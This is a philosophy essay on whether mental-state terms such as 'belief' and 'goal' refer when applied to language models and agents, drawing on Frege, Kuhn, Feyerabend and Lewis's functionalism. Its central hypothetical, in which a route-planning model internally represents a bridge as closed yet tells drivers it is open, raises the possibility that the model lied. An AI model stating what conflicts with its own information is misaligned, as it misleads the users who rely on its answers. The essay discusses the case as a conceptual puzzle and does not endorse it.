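# Do "belief", "desire" and "goal" keep their reference when applied to AI systems?

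## Reference, mental-state terms and stability

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or property it picks out. "Venus" refers to a planet, and "gold" refers to a chemical element. Philosophers of science took a close interest in reference in the second half of the twentieth century because scientists with very different theories had often used the same words. Newton and Einstein both used the word "mass", and people used the word "water" for centuries before anyone knew what water was made of. When such people disagree, they may be making conflicting claims about the same thing or talking about different things.

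The same question arises for "belief", "desire" and "goal". Some researchers apply these words to AI systems, especially language models (neural networks trained to predict text), and others object. Many of them also disagree about what a belief or a goal is, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement, if any, is about the machines.

### Sense, reference and extension

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottlob Frege drew the modern distinction between sense and reference in 1892. People named a bright point seen before sunrise the "Morning Star" and one seen after sunset the "Evening Star". Both are the planet Venus. "The Morning Star is the Morning Star" is trivial, while "The Morning Star is the Evening Star" reports an astronomical discovery. If a name contributed only the object it stands for, the two sentences would carry the same information. Frege concluded that a name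 has a sense as well as a reference. He held that senses are public, so many people can grasp the same one. In a looser usage, better suited to disagreements between speakers, a word's sense is the concept or description that a particular speaker associates with it.

People can therefore attach different senses to their words and still talk about the same object. If a man who has only seen Venus at dawn calls what he sees a star, and a woman who has only seen it at dusk calls what she sees a planet, their claims conflict, even if neither realises it. A term has referential stability when it picks out the same thing across speakers, theories or times, even though people say different things about it.

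A general term such as "planet" is true of many things, which together make up its extension. General terms, too, can differ in sense but have the same extension. Suppose that every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have the same extension, though having a heart and having kidneys are different properties. People who dealt only with such animals would never need to choose between the two phrases, but someone who built an artificial animal with a pump and no filter would.

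### Belief, desire and goal as theoretical terms

A man takes an umbrella to work on a dry morning. His neighbour explains that the man believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. He needs both the belief and the desire to have a reason to carry the umbrella. "Folk psychology" is philosophers' term for this everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states, together with the assumptions behind it.

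According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002), most contemporary philosophers of mind regard belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state that one can report in the form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is a type of attitude and P is a complete sentence. The encyclopedia's example is "Roshini believes that snow is white". Desire fits the same form. A driver may believe that a bridge is open, or want it to be open, and these attitudes share a proposition but affect what she does differently. If the bridge is closed, she should revise her belief, but her unmet desire gives her a reason to ring the council. People use "goal" more loosely, for what someone is trying to bring about, often over a long stretch of behaviour, but also for a company's sales target or the setting on a thermostat.

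One can also treat these everyday words as theoretical terms. Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, contrasts the observational vocabulary of science, such as "red" and "smooth", with its theoretical vocabulary, such as "electron" and "gene". Scientists apply observational words on the basis of what they perceive, and use theoretical words for unobservable things that a theory posits to explain what they perceive. Sankey notes that some philosophers deny that the contrast marks any real difference in meaning. On one view, "belief" works much as "electron" does, because people cannot see each other's beliefs but posit them as inner states to explain behaviour. Folk psychology is then their theory of those states, and it could be partly or wholly wrong, as other theories have been. Other philosophers think that talk of belief describes patterns in what people do and carries no commitment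 to hidden causes.

Sankey distinguishes how a scientific word acquires its meaning from how it relates to reality. The second is the question of reference, and it applies to "belief" as much as to "electron".

### Language models in outline

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes its training in three steps. In pre-training, engineers feed the network a large body of text and adjust the connections until it predicts well which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. After pre-training alone, the network is a poor assistant and may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" The second step, instruction training, gets it to answer the question. In the third, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers,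 and engineers adjust the network to make the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

Reward is the number that represents such a judgement. Engineers can also have a program set the reward, for example by checking whether a sum is correct. Training raises the probability of outputs that earn high reward, but the number is part of the training procedure, and the finished model need not represent it. An engineer who uses the word "goal" may therefore mean the reward, the result that the designers hoped the reward would encourage, or some state inside the trained network.

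As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, which are the model's internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that extracts information from this activity. To build one, researchers label many sentences, for instance as true or false, record the activity each sentence produces, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activity alone. They then test it on new sentences. If it succeeds, the activity contains the information in a form that a simple method can extract, but this does not show that the model uses it.

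Whether a machine's own words refer, such as "bridge" when a model prints it, is a separate question from whether people's words for the machine do. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In one, ants crossing a patch of sand happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a student called Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a one-line article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano (the proof was Gödel's). Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but his use of the name goes back through other people's uses to the man himself. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model may be more like Luke than like the ants, though they do not claim to have proved it. Koch argues more firmly that a model's names and kind terms inherit their reference from the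 training text. A person who picks up a name preserves its reference by intending to use it as others do. Koch assumes that a model has no intentions, but he argues that its design preserves reference instead, since engineers build it to continue the usage in its training text. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that the words refer but rejects this argument, because he doubts that models apply words in just the way their human sources did. He thinks it is enough that models produce words with sensitivity to grammar, which makes each output what J. L. Austin called a phatic act. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that phatic acts need intentions too (a cough that happens to sound like "go" is not the word "go"), and that a competent speaker who invents a name at random does not thereby refer to some stranger who bears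 it. Settling this dispute would not settle whether "belief" keeps its reference when applied to models. Koch assumes throughout that models have no mental states, at least in the human sense, so on his account a model's word "bridge" can refer to bridges while the model believes nothing about them.

### Two researchers and a bridge

Suppose a company runs a route-planning assistant on a language model. The model's input includes a council notice that a bridge is closed for repairs. A driver asks whether she can cross it. Just before the model answers, a probe trained on sentences about open and closed roads classifies the model's internal activity as "closed". The model then answers that the bridge is open. Two researchers, Anna and Victor, have all the records. Does the model believe that the bridge is closed?

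Anna says no. On her view, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so. Something can have a disposition without ever displaying it, as a glass can be fragile though nobody ever strikes it. Sankey recounts that this is why Rudolf Carnap found in the 1930s that he could not fully define words like "fragile" in terms of observations. Since one printed sentence is not enough to establish a disposition, Anna has reworded the question and asked for routes, and the model keeps sending drivers over the bridge. Some philosophers who share her general view would have her also look at dispositions to draw conclusions or to feel surprise, but she finds nothing in the model's inferences that favours "closed" either.

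Victor says yes. He holds that believing the bridge is closed means having a stored internal representation with that content, and he thinks the probe found one. This is a version of representationalism, whose advocates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include Jerry Fodor, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske. They disagree about what else belief requires. Victor might require, say, that the representation persist for some time or have arisen in the right way. We can assume, for this example, that the model meets whatever further conditions he sets.

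A liar may also say "open" while believing "closed", but Anna can still tell what he believes about the bridge, because he will take another road himself. In people, stored information and dispositions to act mostly go together in this way, so Anna and Victor would agree about nearly every human being they met. The model is more like the artificial animal with a pump and no filter. It has the stored information Victor looks for but not the dispositions to act that Anna looks for, so they disagree about whether it falls in the extension of "believes that the bridge is closed".

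### Three diagnoses

Anna and Victor may both use "belief" to refer to the same kind of state while holding rival theories of it. At least one of them would then be wrong about what the state is. Even a large error would not stop them from referring to it, just as Luke could refer to Peano although the only thing he had ever read about Peano was false. But Anna's and Victor's definitions pick out different things, so if they do refer to the same kind of state, something besides their definitions must connect the word to it.

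Anna and Victor may instead be using one word for two things. Green notes that a body of text may use the name "Aristotle" for both the ancient philosopher and the Greek shipping magnate. If one person says that Aristotle married Jackie Kennedy, and another says that he died more than two thousand years before she was born, both are right. Similarly, "the model believes that the bridge is closed" could be false as Anna uses it and true as Victor uses it. A common test for a merely verbal dispute is to stop using the disputed word. Without the word "belief", Anna and Victor might find they agree that the model has a stored representation of the bridge as closed and that it sends drivers across. This diagnosis is easy to overuse because it settles the dispute without making either person wrong. If every difference in theory brought a difference in reference, rival theorists would never contradict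 each other. Their theories would be incommensurable, meaning that they would lack the common terms needed to compare their claims directly.

The remaining diagnosis is that the word refers to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists argued about how much phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape in burning, various materials contained. Phlogiston did not exist, so all their answers were wrong. Eliminativists think "belief" is like "phlogiston" because folk psychology is so badly false that beliefs and desires do not exist, in people or in anything else. If they are right, Victor's claim about the model is untrue, and Anna is correct to deny it but mistaken about what she is denying. Someone who thinks only that no language model has beliefs can still hold that "belief" refers to a real kind of state, which humans have, just as "tiger" refers to a real kind of animal even though there are no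 wild tigers in Iceland.

What Anna and Victor should do next depends on the diagnosis. If they are talking about the same thing, it makes sense to keep experimenting, for instance by altering the activity that the probe reads and watching whether the model's routes change. If they are talking about two different things, they need only say which one they mean, and the company can decide which one its drivers should care about. If "belief" refers to nothing here, they need other words for what they have found. Anna and Victor can't work out from the bridge case records which situation they are in, because they already agree about the records, and the three diagnoses differ over how "belief" comes to refer, if it refers at all.

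## Meaning variance and incommensurability

In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that people with sufficiently different theories may be unable to contradict each other. Kuhn made the argument in his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and Feyerabend in a long essay. Both called such theories incommensurable, a word from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. If rival theories of belief are like that, Anna and Victor only seem to disagree when he says that the model believes the bridge is closed and she says that it doesn't.

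Kuhn at first used "incommensurability" for differences in scientists' standards and perceptions as well as their language. He later confined it to language, which had been Feyerabend's main concern from the start.

### From observation to incomparability

Empiricist philosophers of the time thought that rival theorists could always fall back on observation words, such as "red", whose meanings experience had fixed. Kuhn and Feyerabend denied it. Sankey sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

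1. No observation language is neutral between theories.
2. What a term means, even an observational one, depends on the theory of the person who uses it.
3. So when the theory changes, the meaning changes too. This is the thesis of meaning variance.
4. So nobody can translate the claims of one theory into the vocabulary of the other.
5. So nobody can compare the contents of the two theories, because no claim in one asserts or denies what a claim in the other asserts.

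Feyerabend's *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* uses measuring instruments to argue against neutral observation. Someone who watches the needle of a voltmeter, and even understands the mechanism behind it, cannot tell from this alone that the needle indicates voltage. She needs a theory that connects the needle's position with something in the world. Chemists who believed in phlogiston weighed substances before and after burning and took the difference to be the amount of phlogiston gained or lost. Later chemists interpreted the same measurements differently.

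Feyerabend thought that reports of one's own experience work in much the same way. A man in pain feels an urge to say "I am in pain", which differs from the urge to say "I am hungry", but Feyerabend denied that the urge determines what "pain" means. On his view, looking inward cannot fix the meaning of "belief" either. The feeling of being sure that a bridge is closed may prompt someone to say "I believe it", but it cannot give the sentence its meaning.

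The probe in the bridge case is also an instrument. Its output, "closed", is a label that researchers chose for a class of training sentences, and one needs some theory of neural networks to infer a stored representation of a closed bridge from that label. But Anna and Victor share that theory. They disagree about belief, and neither needs an account of belief to describe the council notice, the probe's output or the routes. They only need records that are neutral between their own two theories, and they have them, even if those records are not neutral between all possible theories.

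The claim that meaning depends on theory is easy to overstate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives Feyerabend's example of the sentence "The ball fell down". When an Aristotelian says it, it is supposed to mean that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place. When a Newtonian says it, it is supposed to mean that gravity pulled the ball towards the Earth's centre of mass. This seems to include the explanation of the event in the report of it. Two people who see a ball drop can surely agree that it fell while disagreeing about why.

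The dependence is more plausible for "belief", because people learn the word together with others, such as "assert", "mistake" and "lie", and explain each in terms of the rest. A difference over "belief" can therefore change how people apply the other words. If Anna credits the model with any belief about the bridge, it will be that the bridge is open, since the model sends drivers across. She will then call its answer an honest mistake. Victor thinks the model printed the opposite of what it believes, so he has to ask whether it lied.

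A change of meaning does not by itself prevent translation. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, observes that two words could swap meanings and translation would be as easy as before. If a language lacks a word, a phrase can also express its meaning. Translation fails only if the users of one theory cannot even define some term of the other.

Feyerabend's example of such a term was "impetus". Medieval physicists held that a thrown stone keeps moving because the thrower has put an inner force, its impetus, into it. In Newton's physics, a body needs no force to keep moving. A Newtonian cannot define impetus as momentum (mass times velocity), because momentum is not a force that keeps a body moving. Nor can he say that a stone has impetus whenever it has momentum, because in his physics nothing has impetus. Feyerabend's point, as Sankey explains in *The Demise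 of the Incommensurability Thesis*, was that the meaning of "impetus" depends on laws that a Newtonian rejects.

Anna does not have this trouble with Victor's word "belief". Each of them can state the other's claim without using the word, so a difference in what they mean by it does not prevent translation.

### How much of the language changes

Meaning variance can be radical or partial. In the radical version, a change of theory changes the meaning of all or most terms, including those scientists use to report observations. In the partial version, it changes the meaning of only a limited class of terms. Feyerabend held something close to the radical version. Looking back after twenty years in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn described Feyerabend's claims as more sweeping than his own. Readers of Kuhn's 1962 book could easily have missed this difference, because he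 wrote there that scientists on either side of a revolution work in different worlds.

In the bridge case, the radical version would mean that Anna and Victor differ in what they mean by "bridge", "notice" and "road". That is hard to believe, because nothing in either theory of belief bears on bridges. But Feyerabend made his claim only about universal theories, such as Newtonian mechanics or quantum theory, which have consequences for more or less everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not apply it even to the change from Ptolemy's astronomy to Copernicus's, and a theory of belief is hardly more universal than that. He did think that insisting on fixed meanings had made the mind-body problem and the problem of other minds insoluble. A follower of his might therefore advise Anna and Victor to stop insisting on the old meaning of "belief" and adopt the meaning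 it has in the best theory.

### Shared reference without shared sense

In 1967 the American philosopher Israel Scheffler replied that comparing theories requires shared reference, not shared sense. A man who sees Venus at dawn and a woman who sees it at dusk can contradict each other because they are talking about the same planet. Scheffler could therefore grant that meanings vary with theory, and even that translation fails, but still deny that the theories' contents are incomparable.

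For general terms, the requirement is even weaker. Sankey, citing a 1971 paper by Michael Martin, notes that two theories can conflict as long as the extensions of their terms overlap. Ptolemy's followers counted the sun as a planet but not the Earth, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse. Both groups counted Mars as a planet, so "All planets go round the Earth" and "All planets go round the sun" conflict over Mars, whatever else the groups meant by "planet".

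Anna's and Victor's uses of "belief" overlap in the same way. Both say the liar who announces the bridge is open and then takes another road believes it is closed. They disagree about whether that belief is a stored representation or a set of dispositions, but they are talking about the same state of the same man, and at least one of them is wrong about it.

But the overlap does not extend to the model. A follower of Ptolemy who said that the sun was a planet and a follower of Copernicus who said that it was not may not have contradicted each other, because only the older use of the word included the sun. If "planet" in that use meant a body that wanders against the fixed stars, the sun was one. Victor's claim about the model and Anna's denial may both be true in the same way, so they may not be disagreeing about the model even if they share enough reference to disagree about people.

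### If sense determines reference

Kuhn and Feyerabend answered Scheffler that reference changes along with sense. Their answer draws on another part of Frege's account, that a term's sense determines its reference. Suppose a term's sense is a description, and the term refers to whatever fits it. Scientists revise their descriptions when they revise their theories, so they may end up referring to something different. Sankey gives the example of "atom", which ancient and modern writers seem not to use for the same kind of thing. Kuhn said much the same about "mass" in Newton's physics and Einstein's.

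If sense determines reference, then a change of theory that changes a term's sense can also change what the term refers to, but it doesn't have to. Frege's principle rules out one sense having two references, but it allows two senses to share one, as "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" do. To show that a term's reference has changed, one must therefore show that the old and new descriptions fit different things, not just that they differ in sense.

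They do in the bridge case. So if each definition has to fit completely, and nothing else connects the word "belief" to the world, Anna and Victor are talking about different things.

Later philosophers disagree about the first half of this conditional, that descriptions fix reference. Those who accept it have to say whose descriptions count and how much of a description must be true of a thing for the word to refer to it. Others reject it, for instance because they think a word's causal history can keep its reference the same while people's descriptions change.

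Commentators usually assume that Kuhn held a descriptive theory of reference. McDowell (2025), in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*, disagrees. He points out that Kuhn called the causal account of names a great advance and hoped for a similar account of natural kinds, yet still believed that theories could be incommensurable. That would be odd if his whole case for incommensurability had rested on descriptions. McDowell concludes that Kuhn held neither the descriptive nor the causal theory, and that both leave out how scientists learn to use a term in solving particular problems. If McDowell is right, accepting the causal theory would not automatically rule out the kind of incommensurability Kuhn had in mind.

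### Rivals need a common subject

People had to choose between Newton's physics and the physics of impetus. It is hard to see why they did if no word in one theory shared a meaning or a reference with any word in the other. Continental drift and psychoanalysis have few technical terms in common, and nobody has to choose between them. So if two theories cannot be compared because they have no subject in common, there is also no reason to want to compare them. Philosophers call this the rivalry objection.

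Feyerabend held that the theories he called incommensurable were still rivals, because if the new theory is true, the central terms of the old one apply to nothing. He also thought that experiments could favour one of them. His example was Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Einstein predicted its statistical character from the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, while the older thermodynamics could not explain it. Feyerabend counted this as support for the new theory, even though he thought that no prediction of either theory formally contradicted a prediction of the other.

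I doubt that this answers the objection, would be one's natural reaction, and there is a specific reason for it.

To claim that the old terms apply to nothing, a Newtonian must say "There is no impetus" and mean by "impetus" what the medieval physicists meant. Yet Feyerabend forbade using both sets of concepts in a single argument. Both parties must also be talking about the same jiggling, or the failure to explain it would not count against either of them.

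The same objection applies with more force to belief. Suppose a man can recite his sister's new address but keeps driving to her old one, week after week. Anna may say that he doesn't really believe she has moved, and Victor that he does. If every difference in theory changed the subject, they would not be disagreeing. Nor could Anna ever discover that she had been wrong about belief, because once she revised her theory she would be talking about something else. An eliminativist who said that there are no beliefs would not be denying anything that other people assert. Even two neighbours arguing about whether a man with an umbrella expects rain would fail to disagree if only one of them thought that dogs have beliefs.

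So we can't dismiss Victor's claim about the model just because his theory of belief is unusual, or we would have to dismiss most arguments about human belief as well. But this shows only that some differences in theory leave the subject unchanged, and the difference between Anna and Victor may not be one of them.

### Kuhn's local version

From the 1980s Kuhn worked out a more modest account, in which most words keep their meaning when a theory changes and translation fails only for a small group of terms defined through one another. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" together with "principle" and "element", and a modern chemist cannot translate any of these exactly without the others. She can still work out what the old chemists were referring to in many cases. Followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus could likewise compare their predictions of where Mars would appear on a given night.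 Kuhn said this had been his view all along. Sankey finds little sign of it in the 1962 book, while McDowell thinks the book's own examples make sense only on the modest reading.

In such cases, people change how they sort things into kinds. A follower of Copernicus says that the planets go round the sun. In Ptolemy's vocabulary this makes no sense, because the sun is one of the planets and would have to go round itself. Nor can anyone simply add the new kind to the old list. Kuhn held that two kinds in one classification may not share members unless one contains the other, as mammals contain dogs. He called this the no-overlap principle. It can't hold for every pair of groupings, since cats and female animals overlap though neither group contains the other, but it is plausible for kinds that people learn by contrast, such as solids, liquids and gases. Kuhn's reason was that kind terms carry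 expectations, so if one thing belonged to two such kinds, people would expect it to obey conflicting laws.

"Belief" could be a term of this sort. Anna expects anyone who believes that a bridge is closed to take another road. Victor expects them to have a stored representation that it is closed, but his definition doesn't predict which road they will take. Most people who believe the bridge is closed meet both expectations. Suppose Victor tells the company's manager that the model believes the bridge is closed, and the manager uses the word as Anna does. The manager will wrongly conclude that drivers won't make a wasted journey, although Victor has said nothing false by his own definition. The manager misunderstands Victor even though they agree on the meaning of every other word in the sentence.

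People can overcome this problem without a perfect translation. As a graduate student, Kuhn found parts of Aristotle's physics so absurd that he could not believe an intelligent man had written them. The passages began to make sense when he realised that the word he had been reading as "motion" also covered growth and other kinds of change. He later compared this to learning a second language, in which a person may understand a word that has no equivalent in her first. Similarly, if Victor's claim seems silly to Anna, given where the model sends drivers, she can ask what he counts as a belief before concluding that he has overlooked the routes.

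Sankey thinks this version leaves so little of incommensurability that it is of little or no interest. Scientists can still understand each other, compare their theories and learn more about the same things. This seems fair as a judgement about the threat to scientific progress. But Kuhn came to think that the same mismatch arises between neighbouring disciplines at a single time. A shared word can then keep causing trouble until someone notices that the two disciplines sort things differently.

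Once Anna and Victor do notice, they still have to decide whether one way of sorting is better. Copernicus's followers redefined "planet" to include the Earth and exclude the sun because they held that the Earth moves round the sun as Mars does. Anna and Victor would need a comparable reason, based on what the states in question do, for grouping the model's stored representation with human beliefs or keeping it apart.

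## Reference fixed by description

The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to decide which descriptions fix a word's reference and how many of them must be true. On his account, people who put forward a theory define its new words together, by the causal roles it assigns to the things those words name.

### Lewis's method

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the idea with a story in which a detective explains how X, Y and Z murdered Mr Body. Among other details, X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The detective's audience has never heard these names used this way, but understands them by the end. X is whoever did what the story attributes to X, and likewise for Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order,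 and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. These identities follow from what the names mean and who did what, so they require no further hypothesis.

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) sets out the method for scientific theories. It divides words into new terms, which scientists introduce with the theory, and old terms, which people already understood. Old terms need not be about anything observable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) contrasts theoretical terms with observational ones, but also explains them as terms that get their meaning from the axioms of a theory, as "force" does from Newton's laws. Lewis's new terms are closer to this second idea, so "belief" could be one of them even if people can sometimes see what others believe.

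The method has five steps:

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence, T(t₁, …, tₙ), in which t₁ to tₙ are the new terms.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, to get T(x₁, …, xₙ). This contains only variables and old terms. Any series of n things that makes it true is a realisation of the theory.
3. State that there is at least one realisation: ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ). This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.
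4. Strengthen this to the claim that there is exactly one realisation.
5. Define t₁ as the first member of that realisation, t₂ as the second, and so on. If there is no realisation, or more than one, the terms name nothing.

Suppose the theory includes "Someone who wants to cross the river and believes the bridge is closed takes another route". Replacing desire with x₂ and belief with x₁ gives "Someone who has x₂ towards crossing the river and x₁ towards the bridge's being closed takes another route". The method defines belief and desire together in terms of rivers, routes and causes, since it is hard to define either without mentioning the other. The theory needs only one variable for belief, however many things people believe, because Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers.

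A theory that defines its own terms can still be false. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, illustrates this with the word "atom". Suppose that, by definition, atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, come in a different kind for each element, and combine in simple whole-number ratios. Chemists still had to discover that anything meets all three conditions. If folk psychology defines "belief" in this way, it likewise remains an open question whether anyone has beliefs.

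The detective may also make a small mistake, such as saying that Y went up to the attic at 11.17 when it was 11.37. His story is then true of nobody, but it would be absurd to conclude that "Y" names nobody. Lewis's solution is that the names refer to the three people who best fit the story, provided that no other trio fits equally well and that the fit is close enough. He later calls this "semantic satisficing" in *Reduction of Mind*. A state can fit a name's description imperfectly and still be what the name refers to, and nothing settles exactly how close the fit must be. He thought it indeterminate, for example, whether "dephlogisticated air", the phlogiston chemists' name for a gas they had made, refers to oxygen or to nothing.

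### Common sense as the theory

For mental words, the theory is folk psychology. In 1972 Lewis proposed to collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour affect one another, and to keep only those that are common knowledge: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else does, and so on. He required only that most of them be true, since a few may be false. He called the story that a prehistoric genius invented this theory a myth, but thought it a good one if "belief" means what it would have meant had the story been true.

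Philosophers call this kind of view functionalism because it counts a state as a belief if it has the right functional role, whatever it is made of. Lewis thought that neural states fill these roles in humans, but the definitions would also allow patterns of charge on a silicon chip to fill them. He thought there might soon be artificial intelligences in which states very different from ours filled the roles, or came close enough.

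If different states fill the role of belief in a person and in a machine, then on Lewis's account "belief" names one state in the person and another in the machine, as "the mayor" picks out one person in Paris and another in Rome. Other functionalists use the word for the property of being in some state or other that fills the role, which the person and the machine would share. Lewis thought they had given the name to the wrong property, but he called the mistake superficial. The choice between the two usages makes no difference to Anna and Victor, since the same things have beliefs on either one.

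### Five platitudes and three systems

An invented example shows how much whether a machine counts as having a belief can depend on details that Lewis left open. Suppose there are five platitudes about believing that a bridge is closed, with unequal weights that add up to 10. A state's score is the total weight of the platitudes it fits.

The human is a driver who has read the notice that the bridge is closed. She takes another road, tells her neighbour, and works out that the number 14 bus, which crosses the bridge, won't run. By next month she will have forgotten about the closure, though nobody will have told her that the bridge has reopened.

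The language model has the same notice in its input. Its internal activity leads it to answer that the bridge is closed and the bus isn't running. But it has no road to take, and the activity ends with the conversation.

The agent is a program, built around a language model, that steers a delivery van. It has written "The bridge is closed" in a file, and the sentence will stay there until someone corrects it. It looks up the sentence when it plans a route or when someone asks about the bridge, but not when someone asks about buses. For now, let that sentence be the agent's only candidate for a belief.

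| Platitude | Equal weights | Inference-heavy weights | Driver | Model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: reading that the bridge is closed tends to produce the belief | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Action: the believer takes another route | 2 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Inference: the believer draws conclusions from it | 2 | 4 | yes | yes | no |
| Speech: the believer says so when asked | 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
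| Persistence: the belief lasts until there is evidence against it | 2 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| **Score with equal weights** | | | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| **Score with inference-heavy weights** | | | 9 | 8 | 6 |

With equal weights and a threshold of 7, the driver and the agent have the belief and the model does not. If the threshold drops to 6, all three have it. Lewis's 1972 rule gives the same result, since three of the five platitudes are a majority. At a threshold of 9, even the driver doesn't believe that the bridge is closed, and eliminativists think that people do fall this far short of folk psychology. With the inference-heavy weights and a threshold of 7, the driver still has the belief, but now the model has it and the agent does not, even though only the weights have changed.

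One could also make a platitude compulsory, so that no score on the others makes up for failing it. If the platitude about action is compulsory, the model has no beliefs at any threshold. Lewis considered such a rule for the platitude that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is, though he neither accepted nor rejected it. Since he defines all the mental terms together, the rule would mean that a person in whom the platitude failed had no mental states at all.

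The agent has a second candidate for the belief. When the program looks up the sentence, it passes it to the model, whose internal activity then steers the van, produces answers and leads to further conclusions. This activity fits every platitude except persistence. With equal weights it scores 8, the same as the sentence in the file. In 1972 Lewis held that when two candidates tie for nearest, the term names neither. At a threshold of 6, then, the model on its own would have a belief and the agent would not, although the agent contains a model and does more with the notice. That is hard to accept. Lewis later came to prefer the philosopher Hartry Field's view that the term is ambiguous between the candidates. "The agent believes that the bridge is closed" is then true on both readings, while "The agent's belief will last until someone corrects the file" is true only if the belief is the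 sentence in the file.

Treating the sentence and the activity as parts of one larger state would not break the tie. The agent's larger state would still miss the conclusion about the bus, so it would also score 8, making the tie three-way. Lewis recommends a similar approach for two calculators that store a carried digit in different registers, depending on a switch. He says we should describe both as storing it in whichever register the switch selects. The inference-heavy weights do break the tie, because the activity then scores 9 and the sentence 6. They also reverse the earlier verdict on the agent, which now passes the threshold of 7, but with the belief in the model's activity rather than in the file.

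### Roles from the science of human cognition

Psychofunctionalists take the list of roles from an empirical theory of human cognition rather than from common sense. Suppose psychologists found that human beliefs fade at a characteristic rate and change slightly each time people recall them. Hardly anyone knows this, so it could not be one of Lewis's platitudes, but a psychofunctionalist could include it in the role that defines belief. A sentence in a file would then be a poor candidate for a belief, because it neither fades nor changes.

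Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use this difference to argue that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires, as a step towards the claim that things can go well or badly for them. Their argument is about language agents, which are programs that add memory and planning to a language model. In their view, a model alone can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program records what the agent observes as sentences in a "memory stream", then uses the model to select the important and relevant ones and write a plan for the day based on them. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met and invited every resident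 and asked what they would like to do there.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for an agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory stream, and the best candidates for its desires are sentences of the form "You desire that…". They think Lewis's functionalism implies "more or less directly" that the agents have both, since the designers meant these sentences to work as the platitudes describe. They concede that a psychofunctionalist may disagree, because the agents are so unlike humans inside. But they add that some philosophers call psychofunctionalism chauvinistic and see such verdicts as a serious objection to it.

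The designers' intentions are weaker evidence than what the sentences do. The designers of the delivery agent may well have meant it to draw conclusions about buses. The party case is better evidence, because without the goal it would be hard to explain why the agent had those conversations. Deleting the sentence about the party and checking whether the invitations stop could strengthen this evidence.

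The charge of chauvinism is also weaker than it may seem. If "belief" refers to a kind of state that psychologists find in humans, then a system without that kind of state has no beliefs, however humanlike its behavior. Saying so is no more chauvinistic than saying that some yellow metals aren't gold. But a psychofunctionalist still has to decide how detailed the theory should be. A theory that specifies how fast memories fade will exclude Smallville's agents, but they may well qualify under one that requires only that a system store information, retrieve it and plan with it.

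Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find that most other theories of belief also support attributing beliefs to the agents. Views that require conscious experience are an exception. On Eric Schwitzgebel's, an agent without experiences would at best be a borderline case of a believer. Anna would look for dispositions to act and Victor for a stored representation. In Smallville, the same sentence is the stored representation and gives the agent the dispositions, so Anna and Victor could agree about the agents as easily as they do about people. This doesn't help them agree about the route-planning model.

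### When people accept different platitudes

Suppose Anna and Victor each apply Lewis's method to their own theory of belief. They would still refer to the same state of the driver, just as the detective and a rival who puts Y in the attic at 11.37 both use "Y" for Peacock. But only Victor's theory picks out anything in the route-planning model as a belief that the bridge is closed, so his "yes" and Anna's "no" could both be true. This is a serious objection to description theories, because it would turn arguments about hard cases, the ones people most want to have, into misunderstandings.

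Lewis discussed a version of this problem in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, where he asked what happens to a theory's terms when scientists revise the theory. One option is to define a term by the current version of its theory, an idea he traces to Feyerabend. But then two physicists who disagree slightly about the value of a constant would seem to mean different things by their terms, which Lewis thought we ought not to say. The other option is to keep using the original version, which would make historians of physics better authorities than physicists on the meaning of "electron". Lewis left the choice open. The second option doesn't help much with "belief", since on his own account its theory had no original version.

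A more promising reply is that only a shared core of platitudes fixes the reference. Lewis already requires the platitudes to be common knowledge, which excludes both Anna's view that belief is a set of dispositions and Victor's view that it is a stored representation. Lewis later came to think that folk psychology includes more than the platitudes. In *Reduction of Mind* he compares it to grammar, which people follow without being able to state the rules. Anna and Victor might then be like two linguists with rival accounts of their own language. They would be disagreeing about a single theory that they both use every day, and at least one of them would have described it wrongly.

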